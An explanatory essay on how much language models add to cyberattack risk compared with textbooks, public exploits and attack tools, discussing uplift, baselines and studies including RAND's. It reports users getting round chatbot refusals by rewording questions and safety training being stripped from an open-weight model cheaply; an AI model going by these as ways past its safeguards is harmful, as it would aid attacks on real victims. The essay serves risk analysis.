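# Cybersecurity Textbooks and Language Models: Comparing What Each Adds to the Risk of Attack

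## What a textbook offers an attacker, and what a language model offers

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data from unauthorised use. Defending a system requires knowing how it fails, so teachers of the subject cover attack as well as defence, and much of that knowledge is public. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer questions and write code because developers trained them on vast amounts of text, including much of this public material. People disagree about how much the models add to the danger that the published material already posed.

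Attacks on businesses are already common. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* found that 43% of businesses reported some kind of breach or attack in the previous 12 months, a figure that excludes any they failed to notice. Suppose a novice, someone without security training, wants to break into a small company's network and consults both a textbook and a language model to find out how.

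### What the textbook leaves to its reader

A general security textbook teaches how systems are attacked and defended, but gives no plan for attacking a particular target. Our novice learns from it how networks fit together, why passwords and software fail, what types of attack exist and how defenders detect them. The exercises use old or artificial systems in which the author has deliberately put a flaw, and the reader knows there is one to find.

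The book contains no information about the company. The novice still has to find out what software it runs and who works there, judge which of the many methods applies, and get working code. When the code fails, as it often will, the novice has to work out why. The novice does all of this on a live system whose owner may be watching. The book also leaves out anything discovered after its publication, and the novice cannot ask it follow-up questions.

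Other public resources leave an attacker less work to do than a textbook does. The table ranks five of them roughly by how much work remains. An exploit is code or a method that uses a flaw in a system.

| Resource | What the novice gets | What the novice still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Concepts, methods, exercises on old or artificial systems | Nearly everything, from studying the target to running the attack |
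| Course with exercises | The same, with practice and correction | Carry the practice over to a network that nobody built to be solvable |
| Notice of a particular flaw | The affected product and what the flaw allows | Find a target that still has the flaw, and write the exploit |
| Published exploit | Code for one flaw | Find an exposed target, adapt the code, know what to do once inside |
| Ready-made attack tool | A program that automates one or more steps | Choose the target, join the steps together, avoid notice |

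The order is only rough because the resources also differ in breadth. A course is of some use against almost anyone, while a notice about one product is useful only against companies that use it. But there are a great many notices. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, counted nearly 8,000 verified software flaws in the main US public database in a single year.

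Resources also move down the table. The NCSC separates "commodity" tools, which anyone can download and use fairly easily, from "bespoke" tools, which specialists build for a specific purpose. Once defenders discover a bespoke tool in use, it usually becomes a commodity tool, sometimes within days.

Skilled attackers also use the ready-made tools in the bottom row. The cyber authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US report in the NCSC's *Joint report on publicly available hacking tools* that even the most sophisticated groups rely on common public tools. But the tools in that report cover only the part of an attack that comes after the attacker has got into a system, so a novice who has them may still be unable to get in. Criminals can buy some of what they lack. Hamin and Scott (2024) point out in *Hacking with AI* that some groups sell ransomware (programs that lock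 a victim's files until the victim pays) together with the infrastructure to run it.

### Script kiddies

"Script kiddie" is hackers' scornful name for a person who runs attack tools that others wrote. According to the *script kiddies* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, such people often do not understand the exploit they are using. The definition in *script kiddie*, from the technology publisher TechTarget, excludes beginners who try to learn how their tools work.

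The two definitions of "script kiddie" disagree about the danger. The Jargon File says the harm is usually minimal because the security community already knows the tools, while TechTarget calls script kiddies "often just as dangerous". Much depends on the victim. The NCSC says commodity tools work because organisations neglect basic precautions. An attacker's ignorance does little to protect a company that has not installed its updates.

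Script kiddies, who run attack tools written by others, are an older case of people acting beyond their understanding. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) recalls that the number of potential attackers grew once such tools became widespread, and he sees AI as widening the same gap between what people can do and what they know how to do. A textbook teaches novices about attacks, but they still have to do the work themselves. An attack tool does some of that work without necessarily teaching them anything. Language models can teach novices or do some of the work for them, depending on how people use them.

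### Assistant and agent

An assistant is a language model used through conversation, with the person carrying out every step. A novice describes the situation, gets an answer fitted to it, tries something, then copies back the error message and asks what went wrong. The assistant looks up information, chooses among methods and writes much of the text and code. Unlike a book, it can also refuse a request. Refusals are one of a model's safeguards, along with the filters, monitoring and access limits that its developer puts on it.

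In June 2023, Hamin and Scott asked four people, three of whom had never written code, to solve beginners' hacking games with either Google Search or ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 with its ordinary safeguards in place. Participants found ChatGPT much faster for simple commands. It helped less with harder, open-ended tasks. It also tended to refuse broad questions about breaking in, although participants often got round a refusal by rewording the question. Participants disagreed about whether ChatGPT was running the code it described, which it was not. One participant followed a wrong answer for more than an hour. Another said that working through search results gave a better understanding of what they were doing.

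The test involved four people and a model that is now more than three years old, so it cannot show how much a current assistant helps. It does show that the person who most needs the assistant is also the least able to notice its mistakes, which is a weakness of relying on one.

An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run commands and act on the results itself. A controlling program gives the model a goal, the model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper, used such a loop for their tests and stopped it after 30 commands. The novice sets the goal and may approve some steps, while the agent enters the commands, reads the output and retries when something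 fails. An error that would have misled one of Hamin and Scott's participants may show up in the next command's output, where the agent has a chance to correct it.

Assessments of how well agents can carry out attacks have changed quickly. In February 2024, Hamin and Scott saw no evidence yet that a language model could complete several phases of an attack without human help. By July 2026, Schneier wrote that most current AI systems, not only the leading ones, can carry out attacks automatically. This is an expert's judgement from an essay that gives no test results, but few people in the field would now defend the 2024 position.

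AI companies treat a model that significantly helps non-experts carry out attacks as a separate danger from one that can run a whole attack unaided. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, makes this distinction in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The number of human operators and the hours they can work limit the first kind of attack, while an autonomous system could work on many targets at once without a break.

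### The stages of an attack

The attack chain is the sequence of stages from studying a target to causing the harm. Rodriguez and colleagues divide it into the seven stages of Lockheed Martin's "Cyber Kill Chain", a standard model in the field. This section uses the NCSC's simpler model, which has four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. Attackers are short of different things at each stage.

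In the survey stage, the attacker gathers information about the company, its staff and its systems. Most of this information is public and the scanning tools are free, so the main obstacle is usually time rather than knowledge. The NCSC estimates that the groundwork for a targeted attack can take months. Hamin and Scott expected the assistants of 2024 to make this work a little faster but not to uncover anything new, though a novice could gain from learning which tools exist. An agent could survey many companies at once.

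Delivery means getting into a position to use a weakness, for example by sending an employee a deceptive email or by reaching one of the company's online services. The novice lacks access and often the skill to persuade. A textbook explains why deceptive emails work, while an assistant can write one, even in a language the attacker does not speak. Hamin and Scott cite two studies from 2023 in which model-written emails fooled fewer people than emails by human experts, but that comparison does not show whether a model writes better emails than a novice, and the models have changed since.

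At the breach stage the attacker uses the weakness to gain unauthorised access. This takes almost no knowledge or skill if the attacker only has to guess an obvious password. But finding a flaw that nobody knows about can take months of expert research, as Rodriguez and colleagues note, which is why mostly well-funded groups have carried out such attacks. Breaching the small company probably takes relatively little skill. Its most likely weakness is a known flaw that it has not fixed, and the novice may find a published exploit for it.

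Affecting the system means doing what the attacker came to do, such as stealing data or locking files. This takes skill, because the attacker has to move around an unfamiliar network without setting off alarms. It also takes nerve, because the novice is by now committing a serious crime against a real victim and, if the aim is money, has to collect it without getting caught. No book or model supplies nerve, but an agent reduces how often the person needs it.

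Rodriguez and colleagues define a bottleneck as a stage of an attack that seriously hinders the attacker. They judge each stage by how much time, effort and knowledge it takes and by how easily an attacker can repeat it at scale. They drew on incident records and experts' estimates, and they concede that quantifying these demands is subjective. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a bottleneck can occur at any stage.

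How much help improves an attacker's chance of success depends on which stage it helps with. Suppose the novice has a 90% chance of getting through the survey and a 5% chance of getting through everything after it. The chance of success is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%. Perfect help with the survey raises it only to 5%, while help that doubles the chance of getting through the later stages raises it to 9%. A model can therefore save an attacker a lot of work and still hardly change who succeeds.

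### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

Uplift is the change a resource causes in an attacker's success, speed or cost, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is what the attacker is assumed to have without that resource. If 10 of 100 novices succeed without the resource and 15 of 100 succeed with it, the uplift is 5 percentage points, which makes the success rate 1.5 times as high.

Both figures are correct, but either can mislead on its own. A rise from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 is also 1.5 times, but it is only a tenth of a percentage point. The baseline matters just as much. If the comparison group had been given a textbook and a search engine, and 13 of them had succeeded, the same 15 successes would be an uplift of 2 points.

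Success rates also measure only part of what a model may change. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. An attacker who succeeds as often as before but needs one day instead of ten has gained a great deal of throughput but no capability.

Marginal risk is the change in expected harm to society that a resource causes, compared with a stated baseline. To calculate it from uplift, one has to know how many people attack, how often, and how much harm each successful attack does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) bases its estimates on these quantities and the probability of success, and its baseline is attackers who use little or no AI.

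Suppose that each of the 100 novices attacks one company a year, and that a break-in costs the victim £20,000. Without the resource, the expected harm is 10 × £20,000, or £200,000 a year. With it, the expected harm is 15 × £20,000, or £300,000, so the marginal risk is £100,000. Now suppose that another 100 novices attack because the resource is available, with the same success rate of 15 in 100. There are then 30 break-ins and the harm is £600,000, so the marginal risk is £400,000, although the uplift to each of the original novices has not changed. The marginal risk may also fall below zero if the company's own staff use the resource to find and fix flaws first.

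## The arguments: does it matter that the information is already public?

A common answer to worries about language models and hacking is that the models know nothing a good library doesn't hold. Written out as premises, this argument from public availability goes as follows:

1. A model's knowledge of security comes from public text.
2. A determined attacker can find that text without the model.
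3. The model gives an attacker that knowledge and nothing else of importance.
4. So the model adds little to what a determined attacker can already do.

People usually leave premise 3 unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Even a locksmith who learned the whole trade from library books gives customers something they would not get from access to the same books.

Most people who use the argument rely on only part of it. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3, comes close to making the whole argument in Big Technology's *Why AI Hackers Still Fall for Simple Traps* (2026), an interview that his company sponsored. "The attacker didn't need Mythos to hack you," he says, referring to a powerful Anthropic model, and he describes the models' training material as open information and practice exercises. TechCentral.ie's *Yann Lecun* (2026), an article on the AI researcher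 who left Meta at the end of 2025, contains the bluntest version of premise 3, that a language model is "just a little summariser of written knowledge". In an older example, reported in CyberScoop's *ChatGPT shows promise of using AI to write malware* (December 2022), OpenAI's own researchers judged that the capabilities of Codex, the company's code-writing model, "do not materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development".

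The argument is right that a chatbot's description of an attack is no evidence of added risk if the same description is the first result of a web search. Anyone who thinks the model matters has to say what it supplies that the text did not, and there are several possible answers.

### Finding and selecting

Premise 2 is open to the objection that public text is of little use to an attacker who cannot pick out the relevant part. A novice who wants to attack the small company does not know which of many thousands of flaws is relevant, and the number is growing. 24tv.ua's *ИИ делает Интернет более уязвимым и провоцирует новую волну кибератак* (2026), a Ukrainian news site's Russian-language summary of reporting by CNET, gives more than 17,000 new entries in the main US flaw database for October 2026, against fewer than 5,000 in October 2025. No textbook could sort through that many entries,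 but an assistant can at least try if the novice describes the company's systems.

But people had ways of sorting public information before chatbots. Search engines rank pages, courses put topics in a sensible order, and scanners compare a system with lists of known flaws. Hamin and Scott think an experienced hacker would probably find it easier to use an existing scanner than to have a model write a new one. They also warn against trusting a model's description of a target, and say a wrong description is no more useful than none. In a 2023 test, ChatGPT answered questions about an organisation's website, but nobody checked whether the answers were true.

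People who can find a text may still be unable to use it. Clive Robinson, commenting on Schneier's essay about skill and ability, says that advice on poisons is in libraries but most people cannot get "from page to poisoning". He used to ask job applicants whether they knew how to measure acidity, and then how to make the chemicals for it. In his experience, many people fail the first question and nearly everyone else fails the second. He thinks AI answers are just as hard for a layman to follow, but he may underrate how much follow-up questions help.

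The argument from public availability is fairly strong when it concerns only finding information. Without the model, a determined attacker with a search engine and a free course loses some time and probably not much else.

### Adapting general knowledge to one target

Somebody has to work out how a textbook's general lessons apply to the company's own network. If the model can do that, premise 3 is false even if every fact the model uses is public.

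Gulf News' *How AI is exposing the limits of security through complexity* (2026) describes a case from September 2026, in which the security startup Hacktron disclosed that three researchers had used Anthropic's Claude models to reach employee accounts and an internal code repository at OpenAI. They reported the problem, and OpenAI fixed it within hours. They got in through a known flaw in software that OpenAI used. The rest of the attack depended on how OpenAI's systems trusted one another's logins, which a general textbook can't cover. The final sequence took less than 72 hours to develop, and one version of the model completed tasks within hours that had been difficult for its predecessor.

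The wider project took several months, though, and the three were security researchers who might have succeeded without Claude, only later. So the case is decent evidence that a model speeds up adaptation for experts, but weak evidence that it lets novices adapt anything.

Sceptics used to argue that AI could not invent new techniques. Matt Suiche, a forensics specialist, told CyberScoop in 2022 that modern exploits require new techniques and that "This isn't something that AI can do yet." Even if he was right, the objection still stands, because adapting known techniques demands much less than inventing new ones. His remark is also out of date. 24tv.ua attributes the jump in database entries to automated searching, which finds flaws that nobody knew about. Those flaws were not in any public text, so Premise 1 now holds for methods at most.

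Antani has a better reply, that models learned on exercises and do badly on actively defended networks. His company planted decoys, such as fake login credentials, that expose intruders who use them. Expert human testers took the decoys 37% of the time and AI attackers 92%, although in 90% of cases the model's output mentioned a possible trap. These are a vendor's figures for AI attackers in general, and he doesn't name a model. If they are accurate, models adapt better to a target's weaknesses than to its defences. But a small company that has not installed its updates is unlikely to have planted decoys.

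### Diagnosing a failed step

Premise 3 also leaves out the help that an assistant can give when a command fails. In December 2022, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of New York University gave the newly released ChatGPT a capture-the-flag challenge that he would set students near the start of a course. In these exercises, the solver has to find a hidden piece of text on a deliberately vulnerable system. CyberScoop reported that the model identified the flaw and wrote an exploit, which failed because of a small miscount. The model corrected the exploit only after Dolan-Gavitt, an expert, spotted the error and told it to look again.

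A novice would often not have noticed. Stephen Tong, founder of the security firm Zellic, told CyberScoop that ChatGPT was good at producing things that were "95% correct". He was speaking loosely, but taking the figure literally shows how much depends on catching mistakes. If an attack has ten steps, and each is independently right 95% of the time, all ten are right about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Catching and fixing half of the mistakes raises this to about 78%, and fixing nine in ten raises it to about 95%.

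Hamin and Scott found that novices are badly placed to catch an assistant's mistakes. An agent can correct some of its own when it receives an error message. But a step can also appear to succeed while setting off an alarm that the agent doesn't see, which is how Antani's decoys work. The reply that models make mistakes is therefore strong when a novice is using an assistant from 2022 or 2023, but when an agent is used, it holds mainly where the defender is watching.

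### Tacit knowledge

Experts know things that they never write down. Some of this is tacit knowledge, which people gain through experience and find hard to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". In security, tacit knowledge might be a sense of which of ten leads to spend the next hour on, or of when a network is suspiciously quiet.

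Even if texts leave out the know-how, a model trained on them might still learn it, because public text contains experts' behaviour as well as their explanations. On a forum, for example, an expert may fix a stranger's problem without ever stating the general rule, and a model might pick up the rule from many such cases. Premise 1 would still be technically true, but the model would have taken something from the text that a human reader could not easily get. The omission therefore supports the argument from public availability only if the model lacks the know-how too, so that the novice goes without it either way.

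Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this in maths tutoring. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to read conversations in which novice and expert tutors responded to pupils' mistakes, and to write down the steps the experts were following. Then 456 people with no experience of maths tutoring wrote replies to pupils' mistakes. Some worked from a version of the model's steps, some from steps that earlier researchers had drawn up by interviewing expert tutors, and some only from examples. GPT-4o's steps narrowed the gap between novices and experts more than the steps from the interviews did. One condition for success was enough exposure to experts' behaviour.

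Whether the result applies to hacking depends on what behaviour the models have seen. Much of hacking, like tutoring, happens in text, as the expert types commands and reads the output, so a model could learn from records of this work if it had them. Antani says that models have seen very little from live networks and a great deal from practice exercises. If so, they have probably learned the know-how of people who solve puzzles, including the habit of grabbing anything that looks like a prize, which could be why they fall for decoys.

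Philosophers also use "tacit knowledge" in another sense. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as Martin Davies defined it, meaning rules that a system represents implicitly and that affect its behaviour. A model could have a lot of this knowledge and still be unable to explain any of it to a novice. This would limit an assistant much more than an agent, because an agent can use the knowledge without explaining it.

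### Sustaining motivation

Premise 2 is about a determined attacker, but most people are not very determined. Someone who opens a textbook on network security to get back at a former boss will probably lose interest within a few chapters. An assistant answers at once, however many questions they ask, and can help them achieve a small success on the first evening.

News Anyway's *AI-Powered Script Kiddies Now Match State-Sponsored Hackers, Unit 42 Warns* (2026) reports a concern raised by Sherrod DeGrippo of Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. She thinks individuals with a vendetta against an employer or a business now have the tools to act on it. This is plausible, because someone is more likely to still hold a grudge after a weekend of preparation than after years of study. But it is a forecast, which she called "probable" and "something to watch",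 and her company sells protection.

Better evidence exists on what keeps beginners going, and it favours the sceptics. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground cybercrime forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. They found that newcomers value the social connections and sense of identity as much as the knowledge, so they think people overstate the role of chatbots as hacking instructors. A chatbot cannot give anyone a reputation among other hackers. However, this evidence covers only people who joined forums, and leaves out anyone with a private grievance who works alone with an assistant.

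### Doing the work

Premise 3 is weakest when applied to an agent, which supplies labour as well as knowledge, because labour can be the scarcer of the two. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes the 2016 break-in at the taxi company Uber. Two criminals had hired a programmer to write a script that tested leaked login details, and it found more than 100,000 that worked. They ranked the organisations by the popularity of their websites and began with Uber. By the time they were arrested, they had used only one other set, leaving over 99.99% of the working logins unused. They already had a way into thousands of organisations, and another book would not have given them more time.

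According to News Anyway, Unit 42 claims that its staff used AI models to do the equivalent of one to two years of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) in three weeks. It also claims that the models could get from finding a flaw to stealing data within 10 hours, which normally takes a team about two weeks. Unit 42 has an interest in reporting large time savings. Its testers are also experts, so these figures are weak evidence of how much the models would help novices.

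The sceptic can answer that ready-made tools, often free, also do the work for the user. Hughes and colleagues found that unskilled forum users saw little benefit in AI coding tools compared with the scripts that already circulated. Skilled users gained more, mostly by asking a model for things they would previously have looked up or copied from elsewhere. This is a serious objection to the idea that an assistant makes a novice far more capable by writing code. It is weaker against claims about agents, because the unskilled user of a script still has to choose it, run it and decide what to do next.

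### Serving many people at once

Even if a model gives any one determined attacker little help, it may raise the danger by increasing the number of attackers or attacks, which the argument's conclusion does not cover. A textbook also serves many readers at once, but it cannot answer questions about a reader's own problem. That used to require a person, who had time for only a few pupils, whereas a model can do it for many people at once.

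An anonymous reader of Schneier's essay argues that the number of attackers doesn't matter, because a defence that stops one script kiddie stops them all. This is correct if they all try the same thing. Suppose that 100 attackers each have a 1% chance of getting into a company. If their attacks are identical, so that they all succeed or all fail, the company's risk stays at 1%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Script kiddies who share a tool are close to the first case, and attackers whose models tailor each attempt are closer to the second. Even when attacks are identical, more attackers can reach more companies, and the Uber attackers' unused list suggests that there are plenty to reach.

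Criminals also compete with one another for customers, hosting and infected machines, so doubling their number would not necessarily double the harm. Hughes and colleagues found encouraging signs that this competition and the models' safeguards were holding back new kinds of AI-related harm.

### Ability without skill

Schneier's essay, which first appeared in the Guardian, combines several of these objections and adds one about character. He argues that ability and skill went together for most of history, until computers separated them. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier thinks this was partly bravado, but doing that sort of damage did take skill. The tools used by script kiddies, and now AI, have given the ability to people without the skill.

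Schneier says that any doctor could poison someone without leaving a trace, and any bridge engineer knows where to put the explosives. They hardly ever use this knowledge to do harm, because "the lengthy process of acquiring those skills also instills a moral and ethical code". He argues that people who have the ability without the skill are often outsiders, and no professional community holds them to its rules.

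Schneier can therefore accept premises 1 and 2. He agrees that the same knowledge can be used to cure or repair and to harm, but argues that it used to take years to acquire, and that those years made people less dangerous to others. A tool that lets people skip those years removes that protection, even if it reveals no secrets.

He does not expect safeguards to replace that protection. Companies can make their models refuse harmful requests or report the users who send them, but attackers will turn to open models that run on their own computers and do neither. Reporting might gain "a few months at best". Developers also cannot remove only the harmful knowledge, because a model that can find flaws to fix them can also find them for an attacker. The remaining option is to use AI for defence as well. Part of this argument depends on his claim that smaller open models are already as good as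 the leading companies' models, but the essay gives no evidence for it.

Some readers accepted the pattern but disputed its cause. One, who signs as Winter, thinks long training works mainly by selecting people. Training takes five years for an engineer and more than ten for a doctor, and in that time anyone with dangerous impulses has to hide them from teachers who can fail them. If Winter is right, the loss of training is worse than Schneier suggests, because a short course could teach professional ethics to the users of AI tools but could not screen out the impatient and the malicious.

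Another reader rejects the idea that a lack of ability ever held people back. This reader says that anyone who wants to kill can find a way, but that few want to, because in a civil society people usually gain more by treating others well. The disagreement is mainly about how many people want to attack but can't, because the more of them there are, the more difference it makes to give people the ability.

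Hacking also fits Schneier's account less well than medicine does. Nobody needs a licence to learn it. Hughes and colleagues describe the early hacker underground as a subculture that prized technical mastery, experimentation and defiance of authority, and whose members tried to break into corporate and government networks. Beginners presumably learned a code of conduct from senior members, but it did not forbid breaking in. A university course may well teach professional norms along with its textbook, but plenty of skilled hackers learned elsewhere.

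### What happened when ready-made tools spread

Ready-made attack tools let people carry out attacks without the skill to devise them decades before language models did, so the history of these tools is a test of Schneier's argument. If he is right, the tools should have increased the number of less skilled attackers, and these newcomers should have shown less restraint than the experts before them.

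Hughes and colleagues describe how cybercrime changed. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a few fairly skilled people carried out a small number of very disruptive attacks. Larger communities formed in the 1990s, and beginners in them used tools that others had made. These tools were hard to operate, so sellers began to help their customers, then found it more profitable to sell the finished service. Since the 2000s, some kinds of cybercrime have needed only a few low-paid workers with almost no technical skill.

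So more people without skill did take up cybercrime, but evidence that restraint was lost is harder to find. On this account, the skilled pioneers carried out the most disruptive attacks, and the tools added volume, much of it routine business. Obstacles unrelated to hacking, such as collecting the money and managing customers, also held criminals back.

This history also explains why AI might so far have changed less than people feared, since criminals could already buy the abilities they lacked. Hughes and colleagues found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier, and that its main effects were in areas criminals had already automated, such as manipulating search results, running social media bots and some romance scams. They describe two possible futures. In "vibercrime", chatbots let more people into cybercrime without changing how the business is structured. In the "Stand-Alone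 Complex", named after an anime series, agents give one person the capacity of a whole gang, which is far from what their evidence showed.

Their paper dates from March 2026, however, and does not cover the agents that criminals used later in the year. According to Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike, as reported by 24tv.ua, an attacker stole personal data from large South Korean banks in September and October, apparently using an AI tool called Artex, and then reportedly asked an AI how to sell the data. An attacker might behave this way if AI had let them carry out a theft they lacked the skill to do alone. But this is a single case, and Hughes and colleagues warn that security firms have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon.

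### What each position predicts

Experiments could settle much of this, because the positions disagree about what should happen to the model's advantage when conditions change.

If a model only retrieves public text, it gives its users a head start, and other people should catch up once they have a good book and enough time. An experiment that stops after two hours may therefore show a large advantage that would have disappeared by the end of the month.

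If a model adapts what it knows, people with only the book should do nearly as well as people with the model on the book's own exercises, but fall behind as the target becomes less familiar. Antani's account implies instead that the model's advantage should shrink on well-defended networks.

If a model executes the attack, the operator's skill should matter less and less. Suppose that experts succeed 60% of the time without an agent and novices 5%. If an agent raises these rates to 70% and 65%, skill barely predicts success any more. If it raises them to 90% and 20%, both groups have improved but skill still matters a great deal. Schneier himself says that current systems all work better when skilled people use them, so on his account this change is under way but not complete.

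| Position | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model only retrieves public text | Its advantage vanishes against people with a good book and enough time | The gap stays open however long the others have |
| It adapts knowledge to the target | Its advantage grows as the target departs from the book's examples | Its advantage is largest on textbook exercises |
| It passes on tacit knowledge | Novices who have read the same facts choose between leads more as experts do | Novices can recite more and choose no better |
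| It sustains motivation | Fewer beginners give up, with the largest effect among the least committed | Beginners give up at the same rate with or without it |
| It executes the attack | The operator's skill stops predicting success | Experts with an agent stay far ahead of novices with the same agent |
| It serves many people at once | Attacks become more numerous and varied, even if each attacker succeeds no more often | The number of attacks hardly changes as use of the model spreads |
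| It skips the training that passed on norms | More attackers come from outside any technical community, and they show less restraint | Newcomers choose the same targets and do the same kinds of damage as trained attackers |

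## Choosing what to compare the model with

Uplift depends on which baseline is chosen, and there are at least six. Suppose that 20 of 100 novices who have a new model get into the small company's network, whatever else they use. The other success rates in the table are also invented, but their order is plausible.

| Baseline | Successes per 100 attempts | Uplift from the new model | Decision it suits |
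|---|---|---|---|
| No resources | 1 | 19 points | Whether the model needs closer testing |
| One textbook | 4 | 16 points | Whether students should have an assistant as well as the set book |
| Open internet | 9 | 11 points | Whether language models in general have made attacks easier |
| Internet with public attack tools | 14 | 6 points | The same, for cyberattacks in particular |
| All of that and an older or downloadable model | 18 | 2 points | Whether to release one more model |
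| Hired criminal | 60 | −40 points | Whether people who would have paid for an attack will now do it themselves |

### From no help to a hired criminal

Almost everyone who might attack a company has internet access, so comparing a model with nothing exaggerates the danger. That comparison is still an easy way to rule models out, because a model that is no better than nothing won't improve on a search engine either. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) pass on the advice to start with a standard set of test questions and to bring in expert testers only if the model scores high. Such questions test a model's knowledge without measuring how much of it an attacker could have looked up.

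A single textbook is the right comparison for a teacher deciding whether to allow an assistant in class. It is nearly as unrealistic as a comparison with no resources at all for estimating danger to the public, since a novice who finishes the book and wants more will go online.

Raman and colleagues say that studies of how much a model helps people with weapons or cyberattacks typically compare it, openly or implicitly, with internet searches. This comparison suits a government that wants to know what language models as a whole have changed. But people can now use language models online, and search engines put model-written answers above their results, so an experimenter who doesn't block these is partly comparing one model with another.

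Estimates based on past attacks have a similar problem. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines baseline risk as the risk when nobody uses language models, and estimates it from historical rates, incident reports and expert review. The best records for this purpose come from before criminals had the models, and they become more out of date every year.

For cyberattacks, the baseline should also include public attack tools. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, makes this point using Metasploit, a free security testing program. The report suggests that models may continue a long trend of tools reaching attackers with few resources, and may not change security drastically. Including these tools probably lowers the estimate of the risk a model adds most for assistants, since Hughes and colleagues found that unskilled forum users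 gained little from AI coding tools. It should lower the estimate less for agents, which can also choose and run the tools.

A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know what attackers can already get from existing ones. The most important of these are open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can download and run them. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through their developers. If the baseline includes a model that recent, the uplift from a new one may be small.

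The downloadable model in the baseline should have its safeguards removed, since an attacker can remove them. NTIA cites a 2023 estimate that stripping the safety training from one version of Meta's Llama 2, without making it less capable, cost less than $200. The baseline also depends on what the attacker can run. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and modify, which mainly limits attackers without much money. But they add that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else.

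Hiring a criminal is a different kind of comparison because the attacker uses the model instead of the criminal, rather than alongside them. The criminal will often be better at the job, which makes the uplift in success negative, but the model is cheaper. Suppose that a criminal charges £3,000 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, so that a break-in costs the customer £5,000 on average. A novice who pays £20 per attempt for a model and succeeds 20% of the time spends an average of £100 per break-in, not counting their own time or the risk of arrest. An analyst who looked only at success rates would miss this fiftyfold fall in price. This baseline suits questions about people who have money and a motive but no skill, unless they would never have found a criminal to hire or would not have dared to hire one.

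### One book and all language models

People who compare "a textbook" with "AI" are usually comparing one item with a whole class. In a simplified example, novices can learn only from fifty similar textbooks and ten similar language models, and 12 of 100 novices succeed. If one book or one model disappears, 12 still succeed because they can use another. If all ten models disappear, only 5 succeed.

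A fair comparison sets one textbook against one language model, or all textbooks against all models. It is unfair to say that a textbook adds nothing to the risk while language models add seven points, even though both figures are correct, because this compares the loss of one book with the loss of every model. A developer could misuse the same numbers in the other direction by showing that its own model adds nothing and concluding that language models are harmless.

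Whether to assess a single item or a whole class should depend on who is deciding. A publisher controls one book and a developer controls a few models, so each needs to know how much its own product adds to the risk. A legislature can make rules for all models, so it needs to know how much the whole class adds.

Some models, however, have no close substitute. If one model can do something that no other model can, withholding it makes a real difference until a rival catches up. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind, that difference lasts less than a year. The delay may still be worthwhile if defenders use it to fix flaws.

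Textbooks and models are also hard to separate because developers train models on text that very probably includes textbooks. In the same imaginary world, suppose that 2 of 100 novices succeed with neither books nor models, 5 with books only, 11 with models only and 12 with both. Models add 7 percentage points among novices who have books and 9 among those who don't, because without books the model also supplies what the books would have taught. An experimenter who takes away the books therefore credits the model with some of what the books would have contributed.

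The books add 3 points without models but only 1 point with them. Their contents could still be important, since much of the models' knowledge may come from those books.

### The missing textbooks in RAND's study

Critics accused an early study from the research institute RAND of taking away the books in this way. The study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), tested whether language models helped people plan an attack with a biological weapon. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours per person. Experts in biology and security then scored the written plans from 1 to 9.

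The plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average. The p-value was 0.64, which means if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of the time.

One critic on an online forum called the comparison unrealistic because the teams could not use print materials, including textbooks. The critic argued that the models had surely been trained on textbooks, so only the teams with a model had a substitute for them.

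RAND's report confirms the ban on print, but the ban applied to every team, not only to those without a model. It was one of several restrictions meant "to maintain consistency across cells" (RAND's word for teams). The teams also had to use English-language sources and stay off the dark web. Another forum user defended the print ban as a reasonable trade-off because most textbooks are online anyway, although RAND does not say whether the teams could pay for them.

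The critic is right that a rule can be the same for everyone and still hurt one side more. But handicapping the teams without models would have made the models look more useful than they were, and the teams with models still did no better. The ban is therefore a weak objection to the finding of no uplift, though it would be a serious one if the study had found a large uplift.

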